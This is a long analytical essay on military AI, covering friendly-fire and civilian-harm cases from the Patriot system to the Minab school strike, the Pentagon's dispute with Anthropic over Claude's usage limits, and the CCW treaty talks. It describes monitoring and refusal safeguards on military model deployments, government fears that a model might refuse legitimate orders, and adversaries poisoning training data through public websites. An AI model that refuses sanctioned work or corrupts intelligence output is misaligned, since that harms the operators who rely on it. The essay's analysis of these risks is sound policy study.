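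Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that a system unable to distinguish aircraft from missiles needs much more restrictive rules for firing, which is hard to dispute. He also asked why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all when the coalition controlled the skies. That question is a little unfair, because the crews thought they were shooting at missiles.

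The inquiries blamed automatic classification, which was not AI in today's sense, and the crews' training to trust it. Predictability was the criterion that most needed enforcing. The software worked as intended, because the Tornado fitted its pattern, but the pattern was wrong for airspace full of friendly aircraft. A framework would have had to require tests with the air traffic that crews would meet, and to stop an isolated battery from firing on a classification it could not check.

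Requiring confirmation before firing is risky, because a real anti-radiation missile could have killed the crew while they waited. After the shootdowns, Patriot crews needed specific authorisation from the air force before they could fire. John Hawley, an army psychologist who led the service's work on operators' vigilance after 2003, thought this "took Patriot out of the fight", because a ballistic missile arrives too quickly for crews to ask permission.

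### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) reconstructs the case largely from the Pentagon's investigation. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airport that military aircraft also used. The plane appeared on the ship's radar at 10:47, and the captain decided to fire at 10:51.

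The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and told the captain that it was descending, as an attacker might. The ship's combat system, Aegis, showed it climbing, but a senior officer who could have checked did not. The crew also took the airliner's failure to answer radio warnings as a sign of hostility, although a civilian pilot may not have been listening on those channels.

The Pentagon's investigation concluded that Aegis had performed as designed and that stress had probably contributed significantly to the crew's mistakes. The frigate USS Sides was nearby and received the same radar data, but its captain held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter. This is some evidence that crew error mattered more than any failure of Aegis.

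The system's design was also partly to blame. Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 without the captain realising, and 4474 then went to a navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who looked up the old number would have found a plane that really was descending. The navy afterwards spent seven years on research and changed the displays, which suggests it did not blame only the crew. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces both this case and the Patriot shootdowns to flaws in how the military buys and develops software. It also describes a fatal collision involving the USS McCain in 2017, for which the navy first blamed the crew before investigators found problems with the ship's navigation software.

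The Patriot crew accepted incorrect information from their system, while the Vincennes crew overlooked correct information from theirs. A general instruction to distrust the software might have saved the Tornado but would not have helped the airliner. The Vincennes crew needed explainability in the modest sense that the US directive now requires of an interface, which is a display that operators can readily understand, tested with crews under pressure. The Vincennes was the first Aegis cruiser to see combat, so nobody had tested an Aegis display in those conditions.

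### Twenty-eight air-defence systems

Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air-defence systems to find out whether these accidents were part of a wider pattern. At least 60 states have operated these systems, which include 11 short-range guns and missiles such as Phalanx, 11 area-defence systems such as Patriot, and six that intercept ballistic missiles. They recorded what each system does automatically, how upgrades changed this, how fast it responds and how many targets it can handle at once. They then studied four systems that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft.

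Bode and Watts conclude that operators have moved from actively controlling the weapon to passively supervising it. In some targeting decisions, a person does little more than approve the machine's recommendation, or has a few seconds to veto it. Five of the short-range systems reportedly take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it in automatic mode. The operator's remaining job, noticing the rare case in which the machine is wrong, is small but very difficult. Bode and Watts argue that states have come to accept this arrangement as normal without openly deciding to.

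The two remaining cases support part of this. In 2014 a Buk missile launcher destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people. In 2020 an Iranian Tor-M1 crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing 176. The Iranian crew had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data and could not reach its superiors. Both units were working alone, as the Patriot battery in Kuwait nearly was. In these three cases, isolation from the wider air picture looks at least as important as automation.

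The catalogue is weaker evidence than the case studies because much of it comes from manufacturers' marketing, defence ministries and the press. Bode and Watts call the entries indicative, not definite. Response time is only a proxy for control, since it measures how fast a machine can act, not how long a crew has in practice. The crew that fired on the Tornado had a minute, which might have been enough with better information.

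Bode and Watts propose three conditions for control over a targeting decision: operators must understand how the system works and where it fails, know what is going on around them, and be able to question its output. The Patriot crew fell short on all three. The conditions are much harder to apply to a gun that must fire within six seconds, because a captain can only exercise judgment beforehand, by deciding when to switch on automatic mode.

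### The engagements that went right

Supporters of these systems have a good case. At least 89 militaries use air-defence systems, and manufacturers have sold around 850 Phalanx guns. Phalanx has been in service since 1980, and known shootdowns of airliners and friendly aircraft have been few since then. Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, wrote in 2020 that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seem to operate within meaningful human control, because they work within tight limits, target munitions and let a person override them.

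Holding fire can also cause deaths. In May 1987, the crew of the frigate USS Stark watched an Iraqi jet for an hour, and the captain chose not to engage it. The jet fired two missiles that killed 37 sailors. In 2003, by contrast, Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or casualties.

People also make serious mistakes without automation. CNA (2018), a US defence research organisation, attributes about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. A fair test of an automatic system would compare it with people doing the same job, and an inquiry into a single accident cannot make that comparison.

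A weapon's error rate also depends on what is counted, and the right choice is not obvious. Two of the Patriot system's 11 engagements in 2003 were against friendly aircraft, a rate of 18% that the US Army called unacceptable. Measured against all coalition flights, the rate was about one in 20,000. The rate per engagement is more useful to a commander deciding whether to believe an alarm, while the rate per flight is more useful to a pilot deciding whether to fly.

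Reported success rates also call for caution. After the 1991 Gulf War, official figures credited Patriot with destroying 79% of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel, but a congressional investigation put the share below 9%. The official count included cases where a Patriot had only exploded close to a Scud. The claim that airliners are rarely destroyed is probably sound, because such a loss is much harder to hide or redefine. It is less clear that near misses are rare, since there were anecdotal reports of several in 1991 and no public record shows how many hours crews have spent in automatic mode or how often they stopped a mistaken attack.

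### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

In April 2024, the Israeli news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published the most detailed account of how Israeli officers used Lavender, based on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the war. The officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They also said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man.

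According to the same officers, the army had checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 10% of them wrong. If that rate held for the whole list, some 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could check all 37,000 in about 26 eight-hour shifts. The error rate does not count the families and neighbours of people the software had identified correctly.

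The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. This only partly contradicts the officers' account, because a database can still produce a list of names, and a rule requiring verification does not show how long anyone spent on it. Outsiders cannot determine which account is right, because the officers are anonymous and the army has not released its review records. The officers' account is still hard to dismiss, because they described their own work in specific terms.

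Less is known about Gospel, and the reporting gives no comparable review time or error rate for it.

Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, accept the reports that inaccurate systems contributed to civilian harm in Gaza. But they think Lavender and Gospel could have passed a formal legal review, because the main problem was how people used them. The criterion to enforce was human judgment and control. A minimum review time would help only if the reviewer had something to examine, such as the evidence for putting a person on the list. A framework could also require the army to repeat its sample check throughout the war and stop using the list if the error rate passed a set limit.

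### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

With terminal guidance, a Ukrainian pilot picks a target on the video, software locks on to its image, and the drone flies itself the rest of the way, even if jamming has cut the link. The weapon is semi-autonomous because the pilot picks the target. Kateryna Bondar reported in a 2025 study for CSIS that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. The hit rate does not measure how often the pilot chose the wrong target, or how often the lock slipped, for example from a tank to a car beside it.

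Weapons that select targets by themselves are less well documented. According to *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, drones with target-recognition software usually operate with human approval but apparently have the potential to attack without it. Reports that Russia's V2U already attacks without approval come from outside analysts, and no public inquiry has examined a V2U strike.

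The relevant criteria are the reliability of the target lock and the predictability of the drone's behaviour when the lock fails. If smoke hides the chosen lorry, a drone that breaks off the attack is still semi-autonomous, but one that looks for another lorry has begun to select targets. Outsiders will struggle to find out which happened, since the drone rarely leaves a record of the end of its flight.

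### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. Satellite images show that by 2017 the school was walled off from the compound and had separate entrances, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings.

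The Pentagon had almost finished its own investigation by September but has not published the results. Officials involved in it described the findings in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). A US database still listed the school's site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The outdated entry was fed into Maven, the Pentagon's targeting and command software made by Palantir, which listed the school as a recommended target for the first day.

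Planners were in a hurry because the White House wanted an overwhelming attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff had spent hours compiling and assessing target lists in earlier wars, but with Maven much of that work took several minutes. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why. The command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no specialist in that work reviewed the site.

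According to these officials, the inquiry found that over-reliance on AI played a part, along with outdated intelligence, haste and staff cuts. They did not say that AI chose to attack the school, and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that no available reporting establishes that it did. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that people made the final decisions on what to attack. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

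Palantir's defence is reasonable about the database entry, since the error was years old and could have misled planners using paper maps. It is weaker about the expectation that Maven would catch such errors. If many users believe that software performs a check it doesn't, the people who supply it and train them should find out and correct them. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind each target, and a person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. NDTV reported that some targeting experts want more AI, for example to compare targets automatically with public sources such as Google Maps. Such a check might well have flagged the school, but the warning would have helped only if someone had time to act on it.

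UN investigators applying the law of war found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and that this "went beyond negligence". According to the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, they also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, though their report is not binding.

Frameworks that concentrate on autonomous weapons do not cover the Minab school strike well. People had selected the building in advance, so Directive 3000.09 would not have required a senior review. The strike also weakens the argument that planners with time make fewer mistakes than operators under fire, because the planners had a fixed building and years of images that they did not use. The missing safeguards were traceability and human judgment. Each target record should have shown when someone last checked it and against what evidence,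 and an old date should have blocked approval until an analyst looked at a recent image. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that a Ukrainian drone developer saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the strike.

In October, Pentagon officials planned to withhold the investigation report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. It had not appeared by early December, though both chambers of Congress had draft provisions that would force its release. Until it is released, outsiders must rely on unnamed officials who may want to blame the software, the White House or the staff cuts.

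Even the full report would cover only one strike. A Pentagon official said in September that more than 100,000 people use Maven (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). No published figures show how many of its recommended targets were wrong or how many errors its users caught. The Pentagon could estimate both by checking a random sample of the targets from the first day of the war, including those journalists haven't asked about.

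## Civilian AI in weapons: the dispute over suppliers' limits

Until the Pentagon removed it in 2026, Claude was part of Maven, the targeting software that listed the school in Minab. Claude is a general-purpose language model that the American company Anthropic also sells to businesses and the public. The maker of such a model can't foresee every use, so its usage terms forbid those it considers dangerous. These terms can act as a safety framework for weapons, since a supplier may know better than a general where its model fails. But they depend on the customer's agreement, and the Pentagon withdrew its agreement to Anthropic's terms.

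### What a supplier can enforce

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude and how they differ in Claude Gov, the version for national security users.

| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov on military systems |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions | Anthropic trains the model before delivery but cannot alter it afterwards |
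| Monitoring | Safeguards detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene | A monitor records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see, and cannot intervene |
| Usage policy | Customers agree not to use Claude for certain purposes | A looser policy, which Anthropic has no technical means to enforce |

If an officer asked Claude Gov to choose targets for a drone swarm and send the coordinates without anyone's approval, the model might refuse because of its training. If it didn't, nothing else in the model would stop the officer, and Anthropic couldn't see the request. If the company heard about it later, it could complain, sue or decline to supply the next model, but the drones would already have struck. Anthropic's terms can't block a request, but they still have some force because military lawyers read contracts and contractors want to keep their licences.

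Anthropic's limits were also narrow. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) lists weapons development, foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations among the uses the company allowed. Anthropic ruled out only lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei, its chief executive, told Bloomberg in June that the company did not know whether the military had used Claude in the Minab strike, but that such a use would not have broken either limit. People had approved the target, so the limit on autonomous weapons did not apply.

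### From "any lawful use" to a supply-chain risk

The Pentagon had used Claude Gov since March 2025 under terms that contained both limits. That autumn, in talks about putting Claude on its own AI platform, GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

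Amodei negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, whose office also takes part in the senior review of autonomous weapons. On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He also gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that the Pentagon needs it.

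Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company, even those unrelated to defence. The war with Iran began the following day, and the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support it, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

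On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote that they were "very close here". They did not reach a deal, and on 9 March Anthropic challenged one designation in California and the other in Washington.

### What each side argued

The government mainly argued that authority over the armed forces rests with the elected president, not with the unelected head of a software company. After an early court decision in the government's favour, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche argued that the military needs full access to any model built into its sensitive systems, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*. The Pentagon also considered the limits unnecessary. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest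 in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported.

The Pentagon also had practical worries. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told a meeting in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A crew with missiles approaching can't wait for such a call, though Anthropic may have meant the arrangement as flexibility. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Defence officials began to doubt whether Claude would work when they needed it, although Amodei told them before the designation that Anthropic had no objection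 to Claude's use in that operation.

Anthropic's argument about weapons mostly concerned reliability. Amodei told Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare dependably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. Amodei based this on the model's edge cases and failures, and said the company was not second-guessing how the military conducts operations. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

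The government is right that a supplier should not decide whether a particular attack goes ahead. But suppliers ordinarily decide what their products are fit for, and a tyre maker can decline to sell car tyres for use on aircraft. "Lawful" is also a weaker standard than "safe enough". A commander could lawfully use a weapon that later turns out to make frequent mistakes, and Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite, permits autonomous weapons that pass review. A contractual limit would have stayed in force until the contract ended, even if the directive changed. This was probably the limit's greatest value as a safeguard, and it also explains why the Pentagon would object even if it had no plans for such weapons.

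Both sides worried about Claude's predictability. The government feared that it would refuse a legitimate order, and Anthropic feared that it would attack the wrong people. A model can make both mistakes, and an army would need to measure both before relying on it. At the May hearing in Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas said that the model "is still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

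### Two courts and two statutes

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on all but a few of its claims. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. By the time of the ruling, the government had largely abandoned that claim. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin found that this distrust came mainly from the company's public criticism, and concluded that the government had unlawfully punished it for speech. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

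On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), which covers the risk that any person may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Katsas, writing for the majority, held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), it held that the law concerns the company's actions, whatever its reasons.

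| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on defence procurement | FASCSA |
| Source of the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Bad motive | Needed, because the law concerns sabotage and subversion | Not needed |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation stands |

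The majority's reasoning makes sense from a commander's point of view. A crew is in danger if its defence system might "fail to engage" because of the model's training, even if the trainer had good motives. The majority also cited tasks that Claude had refused for government users, but the best-documented example is weak evidence about weapons. It involved a health agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

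How Anthropic could cause such a failure in Claude Gov is also less clear than the ruling suggests. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government gave up its claim that the company could manipulate the model after deployment, and that the court relied on Anthropic's role in training and the possibility of updates. But according to Lin's ruling, an update would require Anthropic to train a whole new model, which the Pentagon and cloud providers would test before approving it for use. Those tests would reveal an obvious refusal but might miss a rare one, so the Pentagon's fear was not baseless, though it would apply equally to any supplier's model.

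The broad reading of "manipulate" could therefore discourage safety work, since developers routinely train general-purpose models to refuse some requests. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned in dissent that a contractor would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. A company that openly documents its model's refusals gives the Pentagon more evidence for such a label than one that says little about them. This gives companies an incentive to disclose less, even though testers need to know exactly how a model behaves.

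On 13 October, Anthropic asked for the case to be reheard by the same judges or by the full court. It argued that the ruling had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

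Michael had not softened his position by 20 November, when he told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk because its terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. His claim about weapons development is hard to reconcile with RedState's account of the case, in which Anthropic had permitted it.

### New terms for suppliers, and what rivals accepted

In June, while both cases were pending, NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum that ordered the rewrite of Directive 3000.09, also set terms for suppliers. The White House requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can:

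- prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions;
- disable or degrade the system;
- materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The head of an agency can grant an exception for up to a year but must report it to two of the president's advisers within 30 days.

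A ban on remote shutdown is sensible because soldiers shouldn't lose a tool during a battle if its maker changes its mind or an enemy breaks into the maker's computers. On the facts in Lin's ruling, Claude Gov already met this requirement, since Anthropic couldn't access, alter or shut down a deployed model. The drawback is that a supplier that discovered its model confused ambulances with troop carriers could warn the Pentagon but couldn't withdraw the model.

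It is less clear how the rule applies to refusals that a company trains into a model before delivery. They could count as a way to prevent the system's use, or be acceptable if the government knew about them and approved. The memorandum does not contain the phrase "any lawful use", so an agency could arguably still sign a contract with limits. A company that kept insisting on limits would risk losing its contracts.

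On surveillance, the memorandum forbids only what is unauthorised or unlawful, which does not answer Amodei's complaint that the law is out of date. The privacy group EPIC accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

Other companies took Anthropic's place. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems. Hegseth's January order applied to all contracts for AI services, so these companies presumably accepted "any lawful use". Hegseth had told Amodei that other suppliers never raised Anthropic's concerns.

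OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in an internal memo as "safety theater". Amodei runs a competitor, so his assessment is not neutral. Some OpenAI and Google staff who disagreed with the government's treatment of Anthropic filed a brief supporting the company in their personal capacities, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

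The case suggests that one supplier's limit does little when the customer can buy elsewhere. Anthropic kept its two limits, but the Pentagon no longer had to observe them. A limit shared by all the leading suppliers would be much harder to avoid, though the government could respond with the Defense Production Act. Few companies could afford to refuse the Pentagon as Anthropic did. Anthropic told the court it might lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, but investors valued it at almost $2 trillion when it went public in November. A small firm that sells only to the military could go bankrupt if it did the same.

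### Whether to do safety research for weapons

Anthropic was willing to work with the military within limits. Some researchers think people who study AI safety should help make weapons safer, and others think they should avoid weapons work.

The case for helping starts from the fact that armies will use AI anyway. A researcher who teaches a recogniser to tell buses from missile launchers may save the people on a bus. If careful researchers refuse, the army will hire someone who cares less about the difference, or field the weapon with the fault uncorrected. The Pentagon's quick replacement of Anthropic supports the claim that abstaining seldom stops a programme, but it does not show that the replacements were less careful. The argument could also be used to excuse almost any work that somebody else would do. It is most convincing for a researcher with a rare skill, such as finding the conditions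 in which a recogniser fails, because that work might otherwise not happen.

Critics reply that safety work makes weapons easier to approve and more tempting to use. In an invented example, an army makes 1,000 strikes a year with a drone that picks the wrong target 4% of the time.

| | Strikes | Error rate | Wrong targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the research | 1,000 | 4% | 40 |
| After, with the same use | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
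| After, with five times the use | 5,000 | 1% | 50 |

The research makes each strike four times safer, but total harm rises if commanders respond by using the drone more than four times as often. A full comparison must also include what the extra strikes replaced. If the army would otherwise have shelled the same places with artillery, even 50 wrong targets might be an improvement. If it would otherwise not have attacked, all the harm from the extra strikes is new. The objection about lowering the threshold is therefore serious, but measuring the error rate alone can't settle it, because it depends on how commanders behave.

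The case for helping also depends on the type of research. It is strongest for research on limits and testing, and weakest for research that mainly extends where a weapon can operate. A monitor that makes a drone turn back at the edge of its area restricts what the drone can do, and better test methods can delay a bad weapon as well as speed up a good one. Training a drone's recogniser to work in snow reduces mistakes, but it also lets the army use the drone in winter.

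### Civilian weaknesses in military systems

The third objection is that the weaknesses of civilian models carry over into military systems. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that the debate about dual-use models has concentrated on whether they could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and has neglected how militaries already use AI in intelligence, surveillance and targeting. Commercial models are trained on personal data, which could help an adversary find and target people. They also give an enemy new ways to compromise military systems, such as planting misleading material on public websites that developers later collect for training. Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that it may be necessary to keep military AI and personal data separate from commercial models.

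Anthropic's limits would not have solved this problem, because planted data could corrupt an intelligence summary that its terms allowed. Replacing Anthropic does not solve it either, since the new suppliers also sell general-purpose models. Separation would leave a military with far less training data, because it could use only data it had checked, and its models might translate intercepted speech or summarise reports less accurately. Separation seems much more practical for a narrow task such as recognising missile launchers, because an army can collect and check its own pictures.

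In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should help at every stage of regulating autonomous weapons that use modern AI for targeting or battlefield decisions. They propose defining these weapons by how they behave, and argue that they may escalate conflicts unexpectedly, fail in unfamiliar surroundings and weaken human oversight. They also see a danger to civilian science, because governments that treat AI research as a military asset could restrict its openness.

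Their narrower definition would suit rules on matters such as retraining and unfamiliar data, but it would leave older automatic weapons such as Patriot to other rules. Researchers have knowledge that regulators need, and Amodei relied on such knowledge in his emails to Michael. Some researchers want their profession to lead the push for arms control. But knowing how a model fails is not enough to decide how much risk a soldier should accept, and many of the best-informed researchers work for companies that compete for defence contracts. Researchers seem better placed to advise on which limits inspectors could check than to set those limits alone.

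A proposal known as "decision sovereignty" would have military buyers make the models in their systems replaceable. NSPM-11 similarly criticises dependence on single vendors and tells agencies to speed up the adoption of models from several. If a military can swap one model for another, no single supplier can block an operation, and commanders can drop a model as soon as tests reveal a fault. But two models with the same average score may fail on different targets, so each swap requires new tests of the whole system. Swapping models also makes it easier to replace a supplier that objects, so a limit on autonomous attacks would have to be in the military's own software, outside any one model, or in law that binds the military whichever model it buys.

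## The negotiations for an international instrument

A treaty would bind governments whichever models and munitions they buy, whereas a limit in one company's contract lasts only until the customer finds another supplier. States have discussed a treaty in Geneva for 12 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The CCW restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects, through separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so one government can block a proposal that all the others support.

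At the CCW's review conference in December 2021, most countries wanted to open negotiations on binding rules. Human Rights Watch held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for preventing this. The United States suggested a voluntary code of conduct instead, which attracted little support. In 2023 the parties agreed on a more modest task for a Group of Governmental Experts, which was to draw up, by consensus, the "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the group, which met for 30 days over three years.

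The evidence about these talks consists of draft texts and delegations' statements about them. A deleted sentence shows that somebody objected to it, but rarely shows who did, and a government may have reasons other than the one it states.

### Ban some weapons, regulate the rest

Most proposals now follow a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons outright and set conditions on the use of all others. A swarm searching a city for targets, with effects nobody could foresee, would be prohibited. A Harpy searching for radars over an empty valley for an hour would be lawful if its users met the conditions on area, time and type of target.

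The approach is popular partly because states are unlikely to accept the alternatives. A ban on every autonomous weapon would cover Phalanx, which navies will not give up, while regulation alone would not prohibit any weapons. But states agree much more on the structure than on what to prohibit. Some would ban only weapons that IHL already forbids, so the prohibition would just restate existing law. The ICRC and many governments would also ban weapons that a careful commander might sometimes use lawfully, because they expect other uses of those weapons to go badly.

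### What the experts adopted on 4 September 2026

The group officially adopted its final report by consensus on Friday 4 September, but the chair had stopped the clock that evening and the meeting ended in the early hours of Saturday. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists several earlier drafts. The two most useful for comparison are the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, and the draft of 7 July 2026, which delegations had when the last session opened on 31 August.

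| Provision | December 2025 | July 2026 | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working definition | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on weapons that cannot be used in line with IHL | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Yes | Yes | No |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | No | Yes | No |
| Human judgment and control | Yes | Yes | Yes, with fewer measures |
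| Human approval if the system changes its mission or targets | Yes | Yes | No |
| Regard for ethical considerations | Yes | Yes | No |
| Duty not to make or transfer weapons that cannot be used lawfully | Yes | Yes | No |
| Use only against military objects | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on targeting people | No | No | No |

The December draft defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. In a 2024 submission, the United States repeated its view that the group did not need a definition, but conceded that the lack of one had led states to talk past each other. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair put on record on 4 September that the group understood the final wording to refer to what a system is capable of doing. Some delegations had wanted a test based on the purpose for which a system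 was designed, or on its primary function, but the group did not adopt one.

A drone with an autonomous mode would therefore count even if its maker sold it as remotely controlled and its crew never used the mode. This is stricter than the flow chart in the American directive, which might exempt such a drone from review. The chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group the attackers themselves have determined, such as one particular formation. As in the Pentagon's glossary, a general class of target does not qualify as a specific group, and neither text makes clear whether a formation that has scattered still does.

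The December draft prohibited using autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". The July draft kept this rule, but it was dropped in the final week of negotiations. Brazil and the ICRC both complained about its removal at a preparatory meeting the following week, as recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

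The deletion weakens the law less than it appears to, because Additional Protocol I already treats an attack as indiscriminate if its effects cannot be limited as the protocol requires, and the adopted report still rules out weapons that cannot comply with IHL. The main loss is the word "anticipated". Under that wording, a commander who had no idea which vehicles a drone would strike would have broken an explicit rule, even if the drone stayed inside a small area. A prosecutor would now have to derive that conclusion from the general duties of distinction and precaution. Brazil regarded the ban as existing law. If it was, deleting it changed nobody's obligations, and it is hard to see why anyone needed the deletion.

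**Human judgment and control.** The report affirms that using these weapons lawfully requires "control and human judgment". Italy's delegate said people can exercise both directly or indirectly, which leaves room for limits set before launch. In its 1 September statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch had asked for "human" to apply to both words. In the phrase delegates used afterwards, it applies only to judgment, so someone could argue that software may supply the control.

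The July draft listed measures for putting this into practice:

- a responsible chain of command, so that a person can assess the legal and ethical questions;
- limits on scale, type of target, time, area and number of engagements;
- a guarantee that only a human can change the system's mission or targets;
- a way to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

Norway said the final version contains only some of the relevant measures and omits the one on changes to missions and targets. Suppose a drone is sent to search one valley for launchers, finds none, and extends its search to the next valley. The July draft would have required a person to authorise that change. The adopted report doesn't cover this case, though the commander would still be responsible for any resulting attack under ordinary IHL.

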